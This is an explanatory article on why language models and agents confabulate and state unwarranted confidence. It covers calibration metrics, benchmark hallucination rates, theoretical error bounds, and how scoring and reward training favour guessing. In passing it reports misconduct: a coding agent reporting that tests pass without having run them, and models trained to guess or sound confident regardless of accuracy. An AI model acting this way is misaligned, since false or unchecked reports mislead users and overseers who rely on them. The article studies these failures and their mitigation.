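# Confabulation and Overconfidence in Language-Model Agents: Causes and Mitigation

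## What confabulation and overconfidence are and how they are measured

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are computer programs that continue text. Sometimes a model states a specific detail as fact, such as a date, a court case or a test result, when nothing in its training or in the documents it was given supports it. Researchers call this confabulation or, more often, hallucination. A model is overconfident when its confidence, whether stated as a number or implied by a sure tone, exceeds the rate at which it is right. The two problems often occur together, and then the reader sees no sign that the claim needs checking. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief that he had prepared with ChatGPT, and most of the cases in it did not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel found "bogus judicial decisions, with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations".

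### From token probabilities to an agent

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might assign 92% to "Canberra", 5% to "Sydney" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. Software then draws one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

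The model generates text in the same way when it lacks the relevant information. If a user asks for the birthday of an obscure nineteenth-century chemist, the probability for the day of the month may spread almost evenly over some thirty numbers. The model still picks one, say 14, and the finished sentence looks just like one about a famous chemist. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) traces confabulation to this design, in which generative models approximate the statistical distribution of their training data and can produce accurate or inaccurate text as a result.

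An agent is a language model inside a larger program. The program gives the model a text list of the tools it may use, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. When the model writes a request in the right format, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The model then writes another request or a final answer, and this cycle may repeat hundreds of times on a long task. Tool results give an agent evidence that a model without tools lacks. But the agent also rereads its own earlier output at each step, so a file name it invented at the third step appears alongside real search results at the fourth.

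### A disputed word

The term "confabulation" comes from psychiatry. A patient with dementia, a brain injury or Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome (a memory disorder that follows severe vitamin B1 deficiency) may give a detailed false account of the previous day without intending to deceive or knowing that the account is false. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) proposed using the term for language models. They argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word because it means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. A confabulation is a mistaken reconstruction that draws on existing knowledge, expectations and context, which is closer to what happens when a model supplies a plausible detail. They concede that fewer people understand the word. They also liken language models to a left brain hemisphere working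 without the right one to provide context, a suggestive comparison that isn't based on measurements of any model.

NIST adopted the term "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance and defined it as confidently stated but erroneous or false content. The definition also covers output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts something the model wrote earlier in the same context. NIST notes in a footnote that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human characteristics to software. The same objection applies to "confabulation", which is a diagnosis given to people.

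Some philosophers reject both words and prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech that someone produces without caring whether it is true. Their best argument is that a model predicts the next token whether it gets a fact right or wrong, while "confabulation" suggests that it normally reports what it remembers and fills a gap in its memory when it gets a fact wrong. They also think the word implies that the model generally tries to convey accurate information, and they see no such effort in a system that developers built to produce convincing text. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* makes a similar objection to "bullshit", arguing that it too presumes agency and an attitude to truth.

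A language model produces both true and false sentences by sampling from a list of probabilities, but the computation inside the model may still differ between recalling a fact and making one up. Experiments can test whether it does. If it does, a separate word for making facts up is useful, whatever the word's clinical origins. "Confabulation" can also be defined without its clinical meaning, as a specific statement that a model presents as fact but that neither its knowledge nor its input supports, with no assumption about what the model experiences or intends.

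Technical work on detection uses the term "confabulation" more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next, under identical instructions. This definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats every time because its training data contained a common misconception. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* has a similar definition and links the inconsistency to missing knowledge. The distinction between arbitrary and repeated errors matters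 in practice because asking the same question ten times and comparing the answers will expose an arbitrary answer, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Wrong, unsupported, overconfident

A statement can be wrong without being a confabulation. Suppose an agent looks up a museum's hours on the museum's website, which hasn't been updated since the summer, and reports that it opens at nine when it actually opens at ten. The answer is false, but the agent had a source for it.

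An unsupported statement can be true. A coding agent that edits a file and reports that all the tests pass, without having run them, has confabulated even if the tests would have passed. NIST's definition, which requires false or erroneous content, does not clearly cover this case. An examiner cannot detect the confabulation by comparing the agent's final answer with an answer key. Only the record of the agent's actions shows that it never ran the tests.

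Overconfidence can usually be detected only across a set of statements. Suppose a model reads the totals on 100 blurred receipts, gives 95% confidence for each, and gets 75 right. Every answer is based on something in the image, so perhaps none is a confabulation, but the model should have given about 75% confidence. One wrong total at 95% would be weak evidence of overconfidence, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong one time in twenty at that confidence.

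### What "confidence" refers to

A model's "confidence" can refer to different quantities. One is token probability, which the model computes before it samples each token. Token probabilities apply to strings of words, not to claims. If a model divides its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", each phrasing gets a modest probability even though all three give the same answer. Outsiders can see these probabilities only if the developer releases them.

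Stated confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, such as "about 80%". The model generates this figure token by token, like any other text, so it need not match the model's underlying probabilities. Confident tone is the impression of certainty that readers get from flat assertions, exact figures and the absence of words like "probably". NIST warns that a model may also add invented citations or reasoning steps that seem to justify its answer, leading people to trust it more.

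A model's token probabilities, wording and stated confidence can disagree within one exchange. For the obscure chemist, the model might assign 4% to the token "14", write "She was born on 14 March 1871" without hedging, and reply "90%" when the user asks how sure it is. An experiment on token probabilities alone therefore gives little evidence about how far to trust the percentages a chatbot writes.

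### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. A model can have either without the other, and the usual measures differ in which of the two they capture.

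Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

An ECE of zero is perfect. The measure depends somewhat on how the tester draws the bins. Errors can also cancel out within a bin. If a model is overconfident about law and underconfident about chemistry, and both kinds of answer fall into the same bin, the gap may vanish. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so a large ECE can reflect too little confidence as well as too much.

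The Brier score, which carries the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier, needs no bins. For each answer the tester takes the confidence as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives confidence *q* to answers that are right with probability *p*. Its expected score is then

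*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. So a model cannot improve its expected score by reporting more or less confidence than its accuracy warrants. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the confidence is right.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

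A model that gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers but gets only 60 right is badly overconfident on those answers. If it gives 30% confidence to each of another 100 and gets 30 right, it is well calibrated on that second group.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the first group and zero in the second, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the first group averages (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.33 and the second 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which makes 0.27 overall. For AUROC, the 90 right answers and 110 wrong ones form 9,900 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 60 × 70 = 4,200 of them. Another 4,500 pairs are ties, which count as half each and add 2,250. The AUROC is therefore 6,450 ÷ 9,900, or about 0.65.

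Suppose someone later corrects the model's figures, either by replacing every 90% with 60% or by giving all 200 answers the same figure of 45%, the overall share of right answers.

| Confidence on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% (original) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 60% and 30% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.65 |
| 45% and 45% | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

Relabelling removes the calibration error completely but doesn't change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The last row is also perfectly calibrated, but its figures are useless for deciding which answers to check. Its Brier score is still better than the original's, because the false 90% was penalised so heavily. Discrimination matters most for an agent that must choose which of its own claims to verify, and rescaling cannot raise AUROC without changing the order of the answers.

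### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

All of these measures need a confidence for every answer, which many public tests do not collect. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, records whether the model answers or abstains, either by declining or by saying it does not know. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version, 1.1, uses 3,000 open-answer questions, run once each, from a set that the firm keeps private. The subjects include law, health, business and software engineering. Models get no tools, so the results reflect what a model can recall from its trained parameters, not what an agent would report after a search.

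Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false, but the formula leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, answers 600 correctly and 200 wrongly, and abstains on the other 200. Its hallucination rate is 200 ÷ 400, or 50%, although it gave false answers to only 20% of the questions, and only 25% of the answers it gave were false.

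Artificial Analysis' figures for October and November 2026 vary widely between models. The October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Month (2026) | Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
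| October | Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% |
| October | Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% |

The rate can depend on the effort setting as well as the model. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4%. Rates can also change quickly from one generation to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% isn't reliable evidence of a rise, because the firm revised the questions in between. It removed those that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones.

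The firm's net score helps to interpret the rate. It is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Many tests instead give zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, which rewards guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 in October. Together with a rate of 50%, that implies about 65% right and 17% wrong, which is close to the made-up example of 1,000 questions.

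The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. At max effort, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. Because it failed to answer only 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is roughly 57% (rounding allows anything from 51% to 63%). *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% for a much weaker model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, on the first version of the test, and counted it among the more reliable models for its level of knowledge. Those figures imply that Haiku gave false answers to about 22% of all the questions. Its hallucination rate is less than half of Fable's, yet its share of false answers is nearly twice as high, a difference too large for the change of questions to explain.

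The two rates also cover different questions. Fable's covers the fifth of the test that it could not answer, presumably the hardest part, while Haiku's covers more than four fifths. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a perfect rate of 0%. On an earlier results page from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate of any model, at 1%.

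The hallucination rate also does not measure overconfidence, because its formula has no term for how sure the model was. A perfectly calibrated model that answers whenever it is at least 60% confident will be wrong on 40% of the questions where its confidence is exactly 60%. Each of those errors raises its hallucination rate, even though the model was not overconfident. To find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra is overconfident, a tester would have to collect a probability with each answer and compute the calibration error.

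## Why learning from text produces false statements

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training on instructions or rewards. Even if every sentence in its training text were true, a good base model would still write some false ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often this happens. The proof connects writing statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. If a model's probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones, and the model otherwise matches its training text, it will write false ones.

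### Using a text predictor as a judge

The argument starts from a set of plausible texts, excluding gibberish. Of these, |V| are valid and the other |E| are errors. For one person's birthday, the set could be 365 statements that each give a different date, with one valid and 364 errors. A base model assigns a probability to every text, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to errors. Kalai and colleagues assume that the source of the training text contains no errors, so the model cannot have copied its errors from it.

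They then define a classification problem, "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items come from the same source as the training text and are therefore valid. The other half are random errors, each equally likely to appear. Any base model can serve as the classifier: it labels a text valid if it assigns that text a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The share of test items it mislabels is err_iiv. The two rates satisfy

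err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

A classifier with no useful information mislabels about half the items, and doubling that gives an error rate near 100%. The second term is small when false statements far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, where it is 1/364. On a yes/no question it is 1, so the bound is not useful. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts it rates above the threshold and those texts' actual share of the training source. It measures calibration error at a single threshold, so keeping it small is a weaker requirement than keeping expected calibration error low.

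The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The model outputs each error above the threshold with probability greater than 1/|E|, but that error has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it labels as errors. Their share of the training source is twice their weight in the test. The model must give the texts below the threshold the same total probability as the source does, to within δ. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together the valid texts can take up at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability has to go to errors.

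A birthday that never appeared in training provides a simple check of the bound. Suppose the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

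Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. It adjusts the model to raise the average log probability of the training texts. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by one constant and renormalising would improve the fit. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore finish training with a small δ. Kalai and colleagues also point to OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, whose base version was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and became less so after reinforcement learning. These results support the argument but do not measure δ directly, because they concern calibration on the answer letters A to D.

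### Birthdays and capitals

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary, as opposed to systematic facts like 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule. For arbitrary facts, the share of training examples that occur only once estimates how often a base model will err. Kalai and Vempala call these monofacts, and the 2025 paper calls them singletons.

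Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, a singleton rate of 20%. By the Good–Turing estimate (Good, 1953), the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday is not in the training text. A calibrated base model has to give dates for such people about as often as the source does. The training text contains no evidence for any particular date, so nearly all of those answers are wrong, and the model's error rate is at least about 20%.

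The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other birthdays the training text lacks. The model need not get the singletons themselves wrong, since it could have memorised all 20 million.

The exact theorem has correction terms. For a singleton rate *s* and *N* training examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ *s* − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million birthdays and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. With one million it drops to about 8%, since the Good–Turing estimate is less certain in a smaller sample. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that memorises every date it has seen and guesses evenly otherwise. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum from the same assumptions. Kalai and Vempala had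 already proved a similar bound for a model that writes without a prompt. The later version adds prompts and lets "I don't know" count as a valid answer.

Country capitals are arbitrary too, since no rule makes Canberra the capital of Australia. But there are only about two hundred of them and each appears in many documents, so the singleton rate is practically zero and so is the bound. *FactNet* (2026) reports that on English-language questions, GPT-4o had higher error rates on dates and relations than on quantities and geography, which fits this contrast. But the test grouped facts by type without separating rare from common ones, so it is weak evidence about the effect of frequency.

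More text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many long-tailed distributions, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the sample. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which can turn a fact that appeared several times into a singleton.

### Counting letters

DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The spelling alone gives the right answer, 1, so the model isn't missing a fact. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably.

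The same inequality covers this case, because err_iiv is also high when no setting of a model's parameters would make it a good classifier. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Because both prompts end in "out of", it treats them alike and is wrong at least half the time, whatever its training data. A model that takes more words into account fixes this error, but no change of model would supply a birthday that the training text lacks.

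### How a model can escape the bound

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model puts all its probability on a reply that is much rarer in the training source, which gives it a large δ. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that later training could in principle bring the error rate down to zero. Whether it does depends partly on whether developers' tests reward guessing.

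Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the calibration requirement and examine the total probability a model gives to statements outside its training text. They keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, almost all of that probability falls on false statements, however the model distributes it. A model can then avoid errors completely only by never stating anything new.

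The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, since a calculator can correctly produce a sum that appears in no document. The result is therefore compatible with models that generalise well where there are rules to learn, provided that they abstain where there are none.

### Validity against breadth

A model can avoid errors by abstaining, and a separate line of theory studies how much it has to leave unsaid. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan described a game in which an opponent secretly picks one "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates. The opponent reveals strings from that language one at a time, and after each one an algorithm must produce a valid string that the opponent has not yet revealed. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that if the candidates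 can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm can always reach a point after which it makes no more errors. This was surprising because, for most such lists, no algorithm can work out which language the opponent picked.

An algorithm can do this by being cautious. Suppose each candidate language consists of the multiples of some whole number, and the examples so far are 12, 36 and 60. The language might be the multiples of 4, 6 or 12. An algorithm that produces only multiples of 12 is correct in every case, but it leaves out 6 and 18, which may be valid. Further examples eventually identify the language in this simple game, but they never do in harder ones, where Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm keeps giving up breadth, the share of the language it can produce, to keep its output valid.

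Earlier work left open whether an algorithm could end up producing all the valid strings it hasn't seen and nothing else. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that it usually can't. Their result applies when examples alone don't identify the language, and it covers a broad class of generators, including every model that writes one token at a time.

Avoiding errors may still require only a moderate loss of breadth. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) presents an algorithm that stops making errors and still covers a positive fraction of the language. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), later work by Kleinberg and Wei raised that fraction to one half, the best possible under the rules of the game. Allowing errors doesn't always increase breadth, either. The 2026 paper constructs an uncountable collection of languages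 for which no algorithm can guarantee covering a positive fraction of the language, however many errors it makes.

These results don't assume calibration, but they describe what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, so they don't give an error rate for an actual model. The singleton bound limits the error rate for a finite training set, but is informative only when δ is small. Both imply that, except in special cases, a model trained only on valid examples can't produce the full range of valid statements without also producing false ones.

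Kalavasis and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears if the algorithm sees invalid strings labelled as invalid, and they suggest that feedback after pretraining could play this role. This is plausible for patterns, but feedback helps much less with arbitrary facts, because ruling out 14 March as someone's birthday still leaves 364 other dates.

### Tests of the singleton prediction

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments to test the prediction. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 film facts and varied how often each fact appeared. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%, half of what the simple version of the rule predicts. But calibration also got worse as monofacts increased, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration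 from the minimum rate of false statements, so the experiment confirms the direction of the effect better than its size.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small neural language models on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40% but made calibration worse, a tradeoff the theorem allows. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements and early repetition reduced them by 8–10%, so repetition is not yet a dependable remedy.

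Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, fine-tuned a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. On unseen materials from the same database, a higher share led to more wrong formulas but also more correct new ones. Chemistry has rules that make some unseen statements much more likely to be true than others, so a model can make new statements without nearly all of them being false. The grading was strict, counting a formula as correct only if it exactly matched the recorded one.

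Frequency in training text also affects the accuracy of finished assistants. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers, and used citation counts to estimate how often each paper appears in training text. Their error measure, which counts both invented and missing names, exceeded 98% for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt required a list of names and offered no way to abstain, so an assistant that is free to decline might invent fewer.

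Singletons can't explain the errors on famous papers, which must appear in training text many times. Kalai and Vempala argued that their bound generally doesn't apply to references for this reason, and named limited model capacity as another possible cause of invented references. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that recall is part of the problem. When GPT-4o had to choose the right author list from four, it scored 79% after correction for chance even on the least cited papers. This is compatible with the inequality, which sets only a minimum for errors in writing, so a model can recognise valid statements fairly well and still write far more false ones than that minimum.

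### False and conflicting training text

The proofs above all assume error-free training text, but real training text contains mistakes, rumours and deliberate falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues expect these to push error rates above their minimum, because base models reproduce them. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a fixed share of false training text keeps the expected error rate above zero even with unlimited data.

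Conflicting sources make a calibrated model inconsistent. Suppose seven documents give a composer's birthday as 4 March and three give it as 5 March. A base model that matches this text will write 5 March about 30% of the time, even if 4 March is correct. If nearly all the documents repeat the same mistake, the model will make it almost every time. Kalavasis and colleagues don't count such copied errors as hallucinations. They aren't confabulations either, since the training text supports them, but they still mislead readers who rely on them.

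## How grading and reward training encourage or discourage guessing

Pretraining on text leaves a base model with a tendency to make false statements, but later training could correct much of this tendency. Developers apply reward training, a form of reinforcement learning in which outputs that score well become more likely. They also use benchmark scores to choose between training methods and versions of a model. Both steps can encourage a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but the usual scoring rules reward guessing.

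### Why guessing wins when only right answers score

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the model believes about the answer. The result also applies to models that can search the web, because they face the same choice when a search fails.

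A mid-2025 review of ten prominent benchmarks, most of them from two popular leaderboards, found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, for example, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a failed fix. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so a confabulation may score higher than an abstention.

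Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues picked them for their influence. They acknowledge that HELM, the larger collection behind one of the leaderboards, includes tests on which "I don't know" can be the right answer. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Some newer tests penalise errors, as AA-Omniscience does in its net score. But developers compete mainly on accuracy, which usually falls when a model is changed to abstain more often.

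### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, had slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed on every question it skipped, it would have matched o4-mini's accuracy by getting about one guess in 25 right.

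*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer model became more accurate than o4-mini once the prompt stated how errors would be scored. Its lower accuracy under the original prompt therefore came from declining to answer, not from knowing less. The comparison shows that ranking models by accuracy can favour one that is wrong three times out of four, but it can't show that benchmarks caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in many other ways.

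### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to add a scoring rule to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a threshold such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

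which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) If a model has a 60% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.6 points on average under plain accuracy. Under the confidence target it scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With an 80% chance it would score 0.2, so it should answer. Setting *t* to 0 removes the penalty and restores ordinary grading.

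Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in exams such as the earlier SAT, but telling the model the penalty in each question is new. When the scoring is hidden, a model that answers less often does better under a heavy penalty and one that answers more often does better under a light penalty, so developers can keep disputing which penalty is fair. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can do well at every level by adjusting how often it answers.

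In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA with four frontier models of the time. They also tried a simple consistency check to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 0 stated | Penalty of 1 stated |
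|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, which would discourage developers from adopting it. But when the scoring is stated, the check helps every model. The small gains at a penalty of 0 come partly from the design, because at that penalty a model whose answers disagree picks the better one instead of abstaining.

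Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the penalty and 0.02 when it didn't. But at penalties of 3 and 9, stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### How preference training can raise confidence

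Many requests, such as those for advice, have no answer key. For these, developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. They then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses that sound confident, the assistant will learn to sound confident whether or not its answers are right.

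In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this bias. They took a public set of response pairs, each with a better and a worse response, and added a line to every response stating a confidence score. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. When two responses differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high score, whether the response was good or bad. When the worse response had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models gave the worse response the higher reward far more often than they did without the scores.

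Preference training has a less uniform effect on the assistants themselves. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and found that the trained versions gave mostly high confidence scores. They also measured Llama3-8B's calibration error on six tests, with and without written reasoning. Ordinary preference training lowered the error in nine of the twelve comparisons. Accuracy rose in all nine, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence doesn't change.

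The damage is clearer when the assistant states its confidence during training. In another version, the researchers kept the biased reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Calibration error was then higher than before preference training in nine of the twelve comparisons. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it rose from 0.46 to 0.55 when the model answered without written reasoning. AUROC without written reasoning was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six tests, so the stated scores were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

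Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. The first trains the reward model further, so that it gives higher scores to high confidence on the better response of a pair and to low confidence on the worse one. The second removes the confidence score before the reward model evaluates the response, then raises the reward when high confidence accompanies an above-average response and lowers it when high confidence accompanies a below-average one. On CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, calibration error was 0.22 with the biased reward model, 0.12 with the first repair and 0.05 with the second, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. The repairs brought average confidence closer to accuracy, but AUROC remained below 0.6, so confidence still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

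### Paying for an accurate statement of confidence

For mathematics, code and factual questions, developers can reward correct answers directly. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, so it encourages guessing just as the benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence *q* after each answer, and change the reward to

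reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer costs 0.81 when the model states 90% confidence, but only 0.01 when it states 10%.

The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. By the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

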